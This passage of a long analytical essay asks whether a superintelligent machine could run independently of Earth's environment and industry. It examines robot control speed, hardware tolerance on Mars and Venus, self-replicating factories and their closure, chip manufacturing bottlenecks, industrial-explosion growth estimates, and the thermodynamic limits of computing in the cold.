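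Robots also need fast control. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) estimated that keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 corrections a second, while the models tested could give one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while each model computed its response, so, as in AIXI, the environment did not change in the meantime. Models did much better when they wrote a control program in advance or steered a smaller network that could already control walking. A robot in a remote place would probably also need fast reflexes on board, with slower planning done wherever a large computer can run.

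Factories are testing this arrangement. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for turning camera images and instructions into movement. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes its trial on Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany. One model kept track of the job while another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands to sort loose metal brackets into containers. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, notes that human workers make almost no mistakes at this job. If a car needed ten such brackets, a robot with this success rate would get all ten right for about two cars in three. The trial was a proof of concept in a car factory, which is about as orderly as physical surroundings get.

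Anthropic's Claude, a general model, has also planned drives on Mars. Perseverance followed its routes for 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Claude studied images and slope data from orbit, built the routes from ten-metre segments and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that engineers made only minor changes, including one where photographs from the ground showed sand ripples Claude had not seen. They also ran the plan through a virtual copy of the rover before sending it.

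Claude did all of this on Earth. The plan took 20 minutes to travel 362 million kilometres by radio, and the rover's own software steered around obstacles between the planned points. An AI running in a data centre can therefore be useful on Mars even if no hardware there could run it.

### Tolerance and computing power

| Hardware | Conditions it has worked in | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
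| Silicon carbide circuit | 460 °C and 92 times Earth's pressure, unprotected | 175 or more transistors |
| Perseverance's main processor | Heated box on Mars; rated for at least 200,000 rad | About 400 million instructions a second |
| Phone chip in the base station | Heated box on Mars | Over 100 times the main processor |
| B200 processor | Data hall | About 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second |

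Hardware that tolerates harsher conditions usually has less computing power. The phone chip is an exception, since it is far more powerful than the hardened processor in the same box and has survived there for years. Google's proton tests on a commercial AI chip also suggest that a powerful chip can tolerate radiation.

An enclosure can also protect electronics from their surroundings. NASA's Juno probe, which flies through Jupiter's radiation belts, keeps its electronics in a titanium vault with walls about a centimetre thick. The vault adds weight but draws no power. Keeping heat out is harder, and on Venus it would take continuous refrigeration, which needs power.

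Someone who believes a superintelligence could function in any environment could reply, largely correctly in the case of radiation, that the gap in computing power comes from small markets and old designs rather than from physics. Companies sell few hardened processors, and space agencies prefer parts that have flown before. A newer space processor that NASA commissioned from the chipmaker Microchip can do up to 2 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which cuts the B200's lead from roughly 10 million times to about 2,000. Doing every calculation three times reduces computing power by a factor of three, far too little to explain the original gap.

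The reply is partly right about heat. Silicon carbide transistors can switch at 500 °C, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is only two and a half times as high on Venus as in a warm room. No known law of physics prevents a large computer made of such transistors. But going from 175 transistors to 208 billion takes about 30 doublings, and a similar increase took the silicon industry more than half a century and enormous investment. A superintelligence could probably find better designs much faster, but it would still have to build factories and find out which wires crack after a year at 500 °C, and even accelerated tests take time.

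Cooling a server on Venus would take more electricity than running it. If a DGX B200 sat in a box kept at 60 °C, even a perfect refrigerator would use 1.2 units of electricity to move each unit of heat into the 460 °C air outside. The server draws 14.3 kilowatts, so cooling it would take about 17 more. A real refrigerator might need three times that, plus more to remove the heat that leaks in through the walls. Only a few per cent of the sunlight gets through the clouds to the ground, so the machine would probably need a nuclear reactor, with fuel from Earth.

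## A factory that makes its own parts

A nuclear reactor could keep a refrigerated server running on Venus until the reactor's fuel ran out or a pump wore out. The replacement would then have to come from Earth. Voyager, Perseverance and satellites depend on Earth's factories in the same way. A machine can sustain itself only if it has a factory that can replace every part of both the machine and the factory. Nobody has built such a factory, though people have been working out since the 1940s what it would have to contain.

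### Von Neumann's universal constructor

The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem in lectures that Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He saw an apparent conflict between two obvious facts. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, which suggests that machines can only produce things simpler than themselves. But living things produce offspring as complicated as they are, and have grown more complicated over many generations.

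A machine that builds a copy of itself also needs a description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it seems the description must contain a description of itself, which must contain another, and so on forever.

Von Neumann split the work among four parts:

- The description lists the steps for building a machine, in binary code.
- The constructor reads a description and builds the machine, using up the description as it goes.
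- The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The controller starts the constructor and the copier in the right order.

Suppose a machine consists of a constructor, a copier and a controller, plus a description of those three parts. The controller starts the copier, which makes two more copies of the description. The controller then starts the constructor, which uses up one description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Finally, the controller attaches the second description to the new machine, releases that machine and keeps the third description. There are now two complete machines, and each can repeat the process.

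The description avoids an endless regress because it covers only the three working parts. The copier treats it as a string of symbols, much as a photocopier can copy its own manual without the manual containing a picture of itself. Cells similarly read their DNA to make proteins, and copy it without interpreting it when they divide. Von Neumann devised this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

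Von Neumann's argument shows that self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but it leaves out most of the physical difficulty. His machine floats among an unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of ready-made parts, including girders, "muscles", welding tools and switches, and he put off the question of energy. He admitted that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", possibly the more important half. He also said in his lectures that it is meaningless to call an automaton reliable or unreliable without specifying its surroundings.

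*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) gives more mechanical detail, with computer simulations of simple machines that sort parts and build copies of themselves. The model is still theoretical, and one of its biggest problems is jamming, where one machine gets in the way of another.

### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a team at the University of Santa Clara in California planned a 100-tonne "seed" factory for the Moon. According to NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the factory would use only lunar soil and sunlight to make another 100 tonnes of its own components every year.

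Robots would first put up a small solar array and level the ground. Five paving robots would melt soil with focused sunlight and cast it into basalt slabs, taking a year to lay a floor 120 metres across. Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory, and chemical plants would dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. Furnaces would cast the parts, lasers would trim them, and assembly robots would fit them together under a roof of solar cells.

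| Subsystem | Mass in tonnes | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation transmitters | 1 | Not given |
| Paving robots | 12 | Up to 10 kW |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Up to 10 kW |
| Chemical processing | 15–76 | 380–11,000 kW |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20 | 0.3–345 kW |
| Assembly, storage and repair | 6–7 | 56–76 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar roof | 22 | Supplies the rest |

The total is 63 to 146 tonnes, and most of the uncertainty is in the chemistry. The team called its numbers crude estimates and the design a proof of principle, which is a fair description.

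The team estimated that the factory's computers would need 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes. In 1980 that would have taken some 4 million of the best memory chips, which held about 64,000 bits each. Most phones now store more than that. Storing the instructions has become trivial, but making the memory chips now takes a far more elaborate factory than it did in 1980.

Copying matters because a single factory is slow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a review by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes an earlier working group's example of a 100-tonne lunar plant that has to make a million tonnes of solar cells. Working alone at about 167 tonnes a year, the plant would take 6,000 years. If the number of plants doubled every year, there would be 4,096 after 12 years, and they could finish the job in another year and a half.

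NASA's team proposed to develop the technology in four phases. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from supplied parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would also build other useful things. In the third it would be given only metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth only soil. The team expected the last two phases to be by far the hardest, because each machine that makes parts has parts that must also be made.

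### Closure

A factory's closure is what engineers call the share of its own parts, usually measured by mass, that it can make from local materials. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery (2016) says a factory needs nearly 100 per cent closure to copy itself, counting the tools that make each part. Closure also applies to energy and to information, meaning the ability to direct all the work. The factory must also make enough of each part, and make them fast enough. A factory that can make only half as many ball bearings as it contains cannot copy itself.

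NASA's team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain every element it needed. The team's own design, which used 18 elements, would need 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. But in both cases, 14 kilograms or less was enough for more than 90 per cent closure. Most of the soil would be processed to obtain rare elements that make up a small part of the factory's mass.

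The team therefore suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 per cent as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Earlier studies had put closure at 90 to 96 per cent for space factories that did not copy themselves, so those figures are only a rough guide to what a self-copying factory could achieve.

A factory that can make 96 per cent of its own mass is still far from independent, because each 100-tonne copy would need 4 tonnes of imports. If every factory builds one copy a year, the seed factory needs 4 tonnes in the first year, two factories need 8 in the second, and the requirement keeps doubling. In the seventh year, 64 factories would need 256 tonnes. If Earth can deliver only 200 tonnes a year, imports would from then on limit growth to 50 new factories a year, however much soil and sunlight there is.

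| Closure | Imports per copy | Most new factories a year | Factories after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 20 | About 330 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 50 | About 760 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 200 | About 2,700 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 tonnes | 2,000 | About 20,000 |
| 100% | None | No import limit | About 1 million |

The table leaves out wear. If the imported parts last ten years, 200 tonnes a year can maintain only 500 factories at 96 per cent closure, so growth would stop there. If deliveries stopped, the factories would gradually stop too.

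### Later designs

Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, propose starting with a much smaller seed than NASA's. Their first set of equipment weighs 7.7 tonnes and uses 64 kilowatts. It has five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth would control.

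This set cannot copy itself. It would make a cruder second generation out of poor alloys, with machines two and a half times as heavy for the same job. Each later generation would improve on the one before, roughly as industry has since the 1700s, but with the inventions already known. In the model, lunar industry makes 90 per cent of its own electronics in the third generation and everything by the sixth, after about 20 years. Depending on how fast the factories work, this takes 12 to 41 tonnes of deliveries and ends with 156 to 40,000 tonnes of equipment.

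Electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the first set, or 5 per cent of its mass, much like the vitamin parts in the older studies. Metzger and colleagues accept that making nearly everything except chips is far easier than making everything. But they found that without local chip production, the mass of chips to be launched would grow exponentially with the industry. So they plan for robots to build chip factories on the Moon by the fifth generation. They expect robots to do this "as easily as human workers build them on Earth" after a couple of decades of progress. This is the weakest step in the plan, because the spreadsheet model includes targets for electronics but no method for meeting them.

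The speed of the printers is also uncertain. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) recalculates the first set's output as 24.5 tonnes a year at the 0.5 kilograms an hour that Metzger and colleagues assume for each printer, but 4.9 tonnes at 0.1 kilograms an hour, which is closer to the commercial printers they cite. At the slower rate, a crude second set of about 19 tonnes would take nearly four years to make instead of under ten months. The paper predicts that robots will be able to install solar arrays, tanks and reactors well before they can make the active components inside them, and it treats growth with imported modules as a useful intermediate stage.

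Designers of self-copying space probes face the same choice. In 2021, Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a probe that would copy only part of itself and bring its microchips along. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) instead proposes full closure, on the Moon with some asteroid material added. To achieve this, it favours common minerals and simple machines over sophisticated ones. That rule makes sense for a mining robot but is awkward for a machine built to think.

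### Why chips are the hard part

Chips barely affect closure when engineers measure it by mass. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and the silicon in its 72 AI processors weighs roughly 200 grams. Even if the rack's other chips weighed ten times as much, a factory that could make everything in the rack except the chips would have more than 99.8 per cent closure, yet it couldn't make a computer.

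Production starts with quartz, a common mineral of silicon and oxygen. Removing the oxygen with carbon takes temperatures above 1,000 K, as *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) notes, and later steps need sterile, tightly controlled conditions. Refiners purify the silicon until no more than about one atom in a billion is foreign. They then melt it and slowly pull out a single large crystal, which they slice into wafers. The crucible that holds the melt must also be very pure. Much of the quartz for crucibles comes from one small town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene stopped mining for about two weeks in 2024.

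The next stage is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern on the wafer with light. A Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the most advanced lithography machines. Inside them, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors have to guide it through a near-vacuum. One machine has over 100,000 parts and weighs at least roughly 150 tonnes, which is more than NASA's whole seed factory. NASA's team had allotted about 3 tonnes to making electronics.

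A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, so the building must hardly vibrate, and between steps the wafers need rinsing in water with almost nothing dissolved in it. Chipmakers are this strict because small losses compound over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoils 1 per cent of the chips, only 0.004 per cent survive. If each spoils 0.1 per cent, 37 per cent survive, and if each spoils 0.01 per cent, 90 per cent survive.

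Svedic's remark that vacuum is great for producing electronics is partly right. Chip factories put a lot of effort into pumping air out of their machines, and the Moon already has a vacuum. But some of the ingredients are scarce there. By NASA's figures for lunar soil, a kilogram of copper for wiring would take about 70 tonnes of soil, even with perfect extraction, compared with a few hundred kilograms of typical copper ore on Earth. A kilogram of neon, which the lasers in older lithography machines use, would take about 360 tonnes of lunar soil. Tin would take 1,100 tonnes and tungsten 2,800. Lunar dust would also be a problem, and Metzger and colleagues set aside 80 tonnes of construction equipment to build clean laboratories.

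On Earth, thousands of companies divide up this work, and some items have only one or two good suppliers. This supply chain is slow to expand, partly because a new chip factory takes years to build and equip. When AI companies began buying far more memory chips in 2025, manufacturers could not keep up and prices rose steeply.

Some of this complexity comes from economics, though. ASML buys parts from specialists because that is cheaper than making them, but a single owner could in principle do all the work. A self-sufficient factory could also settle for simpler chips. Intel made its 4004 processor in 1971 without extreme ultraviolet light, but the chip had only 2,300 transistors. Matching the transistor count of one B200 would take 90 million 4004s, each far slower and less energy-efficient. A machine can gain independence by giving up computing power, as with the heatproof circuits for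 Venus.

A defender of environment-independence could better reply that chips are light enough to stockpile. If a base ran 10,000 processors and 5 per cent failed each year, it would need 500 replacements a year, containing about 1.5 kilograms of silicon. A century's supply would come to 150 kilograms, plus memory and packaging. If the spares lasted that long in storage and the base could make everything else, it could run for a hundred years without a chip factory. But a base that doubled in size every year would use up the same stockpile in about three years.

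### The industrial explosion

All these designs begin with a small seed in an empty place. An AI on Earth would begin with the world economy, which already has full closure if one counts the people who work in it. NASA's team made this point in 1980. The AI would have to replace those workers, and people mainly disagree about how fast that could happen and what the machines could do afterwards.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) argues that growth could become extremely fast, and describes three stages. Davidson and Hadshar work at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, and present their analysis as a rough research note.

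AI systems would first direct human workers, for instance through phones with cameras. Better individual work might double output, better-run companies might triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs might double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robot factories. The final stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines would build things atom by atom.

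Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time of the robot economy in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturers, which add about $2.60 of value a year for every $5.40 of buildings and equipment they use. If all of that value went into new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They think AI management could make this two to four times faster, which gives a year or less.

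The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories for the robots to work in lengthens this to one or two years, and replacing paid designers and managers with cheap AI shortens it to about one year. The appendix's final estimate is nevertheless "a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

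In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Moorhouse (2026), Damon Binder, who trained as a physicist, explained how he used more detailed data. He used economists' input–output tables, which list what each industry buys from every other and so can show how quickly all the industries together could expand if labour were free. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* gives his main result as doubling roughly once a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. A person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that such analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

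A doubling time calculated in dollars can also hide a shortage of one essential input. Suppose robot factories could double their output every year, but the supply of chips grows by only 30 per cent a year. If every robot needs the same number of chips, the number of robots made each year can grow by only 30 per cent too. After ten years, output would be about 14 times as high, compared with 1,024 times if it had doubled annually. A lunar factory that relies on imports from Earth has the same problem. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other kind of capital could limit growth if it improves more slowly than robots do.

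They expect the doublings to speed up, because things usually get cheaper as people make more of them. Judging from other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. They also estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots at 100 watts each, a billion times the number of humanoids built by 2025. By the time production had grown that much, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days on their cautious assumption, a few hours on the middle one, and less than a second on the most aggressive.

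No factory can double in under a second, so the extrapolation must break down somewhere, but it doesn't show where. Davidson and Hadshar rely more on biology for an upper limit. Fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible rate. That is true, but a fly's doubling time leaves out the time other organisms took to make its food.

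### Living cells and molecular manufacturing

The argument for the final stage rests on better evidence than the growth curves do. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill describe this stage as atomically precise manufacturing, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler set out at length in *Nanosystems* (1992). Tiny machines would put molecules together in chosen positions, and some would build more of themselves. Small machines have a speed advantage because they have more surface relative to their mass, so they can take in material faster.

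Living cells show that complete closure is possible on a tiny scale. The bacterium *E. coli* weighs about a trillionth of a gram, builds itself mostly from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and can double in 20 minutes in good conditions. Its DNA holds about 9 million bits, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the memory NASA's team wanted for its factory. Cells can also build computing hardware, since a human brain grows without a lithography machine. Self-copying, and even intelligence, therefore don't require rare metals or a 150-tonne machine.

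Living things are the only small systems known to make all their own parts, and they do so only in a narrow range of surroundings. Cells need liquid water and the right chemicals, and no known organism grows above about 122 °C. The brain needs a living body and takes years to mature. Machines are supposed to be free of these needs. Silicon electronics can work without water or air, but nobody has found a small, self-contained way to make them.

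Drexler's machines would combine the advantages of both, since they could be made of hard, dry materials and might work where no cell could. No known physical law rules them out, and von Neumann's scheme would cover the logic of copying them. However, cells do not show that such machines would work, because a cell makes a limited set of molecules in water with the help of random jostling, rather than placing atoms one by one in a vacuum. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory of either kind, so its speed and operating range are still guesses.

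### Disagreements about physics and about time

Physics almost certainly allows a machine system to make all its own parts. Cells do this on a small scale, and the world economy does it on a large scale with human help. A superintelligence could presumably do the work that humans do now.

Whether a place has the right ingredients also depends partly on physics. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) argues that extremely advanced technology would reduce most material shortages to a shortage of energy, because enough energy can recover almost any element from almost anywhere. Pueyo also notes that today's electronics rely on elements that are becoming scarce and take enormous amounts of energy to recover once dispersed, whereas human bodies use common elements that nature recycles. Pueyo concludes that intelligent machines could be expensive,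 and that their makers might switch to more common materials or to hybrids of machine and living tissue. Intelligence can help find designs that use less of an element such as tungsten, but it can't increase the amount in the soil.

Most of the remaining disagreement is about time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, estimated the chance that AI would be doing nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps and got 0.4 per cent. They gave a 46 per cent chance to one of those steps, a massive increase in the production of chips and power. They thought manufacturing would be easy if the AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, but that the investment would be nearly impossible to make in time if it needed a billion.

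Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates for software predate the advances of the past three years and are now mainly of historical interest. Their point about factories has held up better, but it concerns a 2043 deadline, and they thought such AI was possible and much more likely after that date. Davidson and Hadshar accept that physical growth would start later than growth in AI's abilities and be slower at first, because building a factory takes longer than copying a program. The two papers differ on how many years the delay would last.

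A superintelligence could greatly shorten some delays. Wafers spend much of their three months waiting in queues, and better scheduling would reduce that. Better models of the chemistry could mean fewer failed experiments. Other delays are harder to avoid. Concrete has to set, crystals grow at a limited speed, and parts meant to last for years need long tests, as the Venus circuits did.

The size of a self-sufficient factory matters because a small one would be quick to build and easy to send somewhere else. NASA's team wrote in 1982 that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and nobody knows it now. Known examples of self-sufficient systems range from a bacterium to the whole of human industry, and so far only human industry has made an advanced processor.

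## Computing in the cold

If a machine already had all the processors and spare parts it needed and could run them anywhere, Svedic's comparison suggests it should choose somewhere cold. Physics seems to support this, because the minimum energy a computer needs to erase a bit is proportional to its temperature. For this reason, some researchers have suggested that advanced machines would move to the outer Galaxy, or stay dormant for a trillion years until the universe cools.

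A running computer in a cold place can keep itself warm with its waste heat and some insulation, so the cold rarely harms a machine that stays switched on. It is harder to say whether the computer itself should be cold.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out in 1961 why erasing information releases heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible pasts lead to the same present. But the laws that govern atoms never merge two different states into one. As Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains, the information has to go somewhere, and if it leaves the computer's memory it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The minimum is

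E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At 300 K, a warm room, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 3 K, slightly above the temperature of empty space, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, so the same energy can erase a hundred times as many bits.

Today's chips operate far above this limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that switching one gate in a modern chip takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the limit at 300 K. (CMOS is the standard way of making silicon chips.) Moving data takes even more energy. Fetching one bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, or 1.7 billion times the limit.

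Some of this gap is unavoidable. If only kT ln 2 of energy separated a 0 from a 1, thermal motion would flip the bit about half the time, so a reliable switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. Much of the rest goes into charging the wires between transistors. Ho and colleagues estimate that ordinary chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. At the recent pace, that would take about 20 years. Even then, one calculation on 4-bit numbers would release about 74,000 times kT ln 2.

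The energy needed to charge a wire is ½CV², where C is the wire's capacity to hold charge and V is the voltage. Temperature does not appear in that formula, so cooling an ordinary chip from 300 K to 30 K would not cut its energy use tenfold, although its theoretical minimum, the Landauer limit, would be ten times lower. In Svedic's polar cold, at −50 °C, the limit is about a quarter lower than at 27 °C, which makes no practical difference to a chip operating tens of thousands of times above it.

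### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that lose information. The operation NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none, because the input can be worked out from the output. AND does lose information, because it gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs.

A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step. Lloyd describes a gate with three inputs that leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it becomes the AND of the other two. Running the gate again returns the third bit to 0 without erasing anything.

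In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that any computation can work this way. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and runs its steps backwards to clear the workspace. The computer also needs "adiabatic" circuits, which move charge gradually and recover most of the energy instead of letting it turn into heat. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), this combination is the only way around the Landauer limit, and no known law sets a minimum energy for it. Engineers have built adiabatic circuits that waste much less energy than conventional ones.

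But a reversible computer still has to erase some bits. It does so when it blanks used memory to make room for new answers and when it removes errors. If one step in a million goes wrong, the computer must erase roughly one bit per million steps, so its minimum energy per step is about a millionth of Landauer's figure.

Computing faster also wastes more energy. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, a reply to a theory that aliens are dormant, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) point out that driving a computation forward causes a kind of friction. The energy lost per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. But errors accumulate over time, so running very slowly is wasteful too. Suppose friction loses 1 unit of energy in a one-second step, and errors add a loss of 0.01 units per second. The total loss is 1.01 units for a one-second step,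 falls to its minimum of 0.2 for a ten-second step, and rises back to 1.01 for a hundred-second step.

### Efficiency and speed

A cold computer can erase a bit with less heat, but it also has much more trouble getting rid of heat. A perfect radiator gives off σT⁴ watts per square metre. If the computer works at the Landauer limit, the number of bits that each square metre of radiator lets it erase per second is

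σT⁴ ÷ (kT ln 2) = σT³ ÷ (k ln 2)

The table applies this to a machine far from any star, with one square metre of radiator and a battery that holds a megajoule, roughly enough to drive an electric car a mile.

| Temperature | Bits erased per joule | Heat radiated | Bits erased per second | Time to use a megajoule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 459 W | 1.6 × 10²³ | 36 minutes |
| 30 K | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 0.046 W | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 months |
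| 3 K | 3.5 × 10²² | 0.0000015 W | 5 × 10¹⁶ | About 22,000 years |

Cooling the machine from 300 K to 30 K gives ten times as many erasures per joule but a thousand times fewer per second. To keep its old speed, the colder machine would need a thousand square metres of radiator, although it would draw only a tenth of the power. Cooling from 30 K to 3 K reduces speed by an even larger factor, because the sky is at about 2.7 K and the radiator absorbs two-thirds as much heat as it emits.

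Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, finds that an ideal machine could do a third better than the simple formula predicts because of the way radiation carries entropy, a measure of disorder, though the dependence on T³ stays the same. Wright also concludes that a structure that computes with a star's light generally makes the best use of its material when it is small and hot.

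Running present-day hardware cold would require a much larger radiator without reducing the energy used to erase each bit. If a DGX B200 server could run at 30 K on the same power, its radiator would have to grow from 35 square metres to 350,000, or about 50 football pitches.

Lloyd's ultimate limits also imply that the fastest computers would be hot. He imagines a one-kilogram computer in a one-litre box that devotes its entire mass-energy to logic. Quantum mechanics would allow it 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second on about 10³¹ bits. To reach both limits, the computer would have to turn all its matter into energy, at around 590 million K, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even with one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* later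 lowered the speed limit by a factor of a thousand for parallel computing and a billion for serial computing. Lloyd doesn't expect anyone to build such a machine, but he thinks a kilogram of ordinary matter might reach 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

The most ambitious argument for computing in the cold is in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017). The paper tries to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is old and large enough for many civilisations, yet nobody has seen any. It suggests that the aliens are aestivating, which means sleeping through a hot season.

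The argument starts from the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now at about 2.7 K and cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, set by faint radiation associated with the expansion. The Landauer limit would then be about 10³⁰ times lower than it is today. A civilisation that cared about total computation and did not mind waiting could save its energy until then and do about 10³⁰ times as much computation with it. The mass-energy of the Earth would then power more computation than that of the observable universe could today.

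Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that the practical gain would be smaller, because a working computer heats itself. They consider a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies, about 160 million light years in radius. At 10⁻³⁰ K, it would take 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. If it had to use up its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, before protons might decay, it would run at about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K. That is about 350,000 times colder than the sky today, so each joule would erase about 350,000 times as many bits, rather than 10³⁰ times as many.

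The same calculation shows that a machine can get more computation from its stored energy by running more slowly. If a machine of fixed size is much warmer than the sky, cutting its power use to a sixteenth halves its temperature. It then gets twice as much computation from the same energy, but at an eighth of the speed.

Bennett and colleagues accept Landauer's limit but see no need to wait for the universe to cool. They argue that the scarce resource is negentropy, the amount of disorder a system could still absorb before reaching equilibrium. One bit of negentropy can erase one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that the waste must go into the background radiation, but the universe is full of objects that are out of equilibrium with each other and could absorb it instead.

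For example, an ideal engine can run between two metal blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 200 K, that each need 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. The engine can power a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cooler block until both blocks reach 300 K. By then their total entropy has risen by 1,000 × ln(300² ÷ (400 × 200)), or about 118 joules per kelvin, which is enough to erase 1.2 × 10²⁵ bits regardless of the sky's temperature.

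Once the blocks are equally warm, their owner can still erase bits by letting heat flow to the sky, and at this stage waiting does help. By Bennett and colleagues' formula, the owner could erase another 2 × 10²⁸ bits with the sky at 3 K, or 2 × 10²⁹ after waiting for the sky to cool to 0.3 K. Using up the temperature difference between the blocks today doesn't reduce that later gain. Bennett and colleagues add that a civilisation could postpone even this stage by trapping some of the background radiation in a container and using it as another place to put disorder. They see no reason for a civilisation to wait before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used it up.

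Bennett and colleagues make the stronger argument about sleeping aliens. A civilisation that can start computing today without reducing what it can compute later has no reason to stay idle, and its wish to control more matter should make it more visible. But Sandberg and colleagues are right that cold can greatly increase how much computing a fixed store of energy can support. In the example, the blocks' exchange with the sky erases over a thousand times as many bits as the exchange between them, and waiting does increase that larger share. Both sides assume nearly perfect machines and insulation, and Bennett and colleagues warn that a more realistic model of the expanding universe could undermine both conclusions.

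There are other reasons not to sleep. In his Overcoming Bias post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson recommends running slowly to reduce friction but starting as soon as possible, and he notes that a civilisation would have to stay active enough to notice an attack. A commenter on a forum post about *That is not dead which can eternal lie* argued that anything that used matter and energy immediately would soon outgrow anything that saved them. Sandberg and colleagues answer that sleepers could leave automatic defences behind. That might work, but these defences would use energy and have to keep working for a very long time.

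### Cold chips, batteries and superconductors

Moderate cold improves ordinary chips. At 77 K, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, transistors leak much less current and metal wires conduct better, so a chip can run faster or at a lower voltage. Hobbyists have used liquid nitrogen to push desktop processors past 8 gigahertz. Below a few tens of kelvin, silicon can have too few mobile charges, the opposite of its problem on Venus. The charges stay bound to the added atoms that should supply them, and parts of the chip stop conducting properly. Engineers can design around this, and have built silicon chips that control quantum computers at about 4 K.

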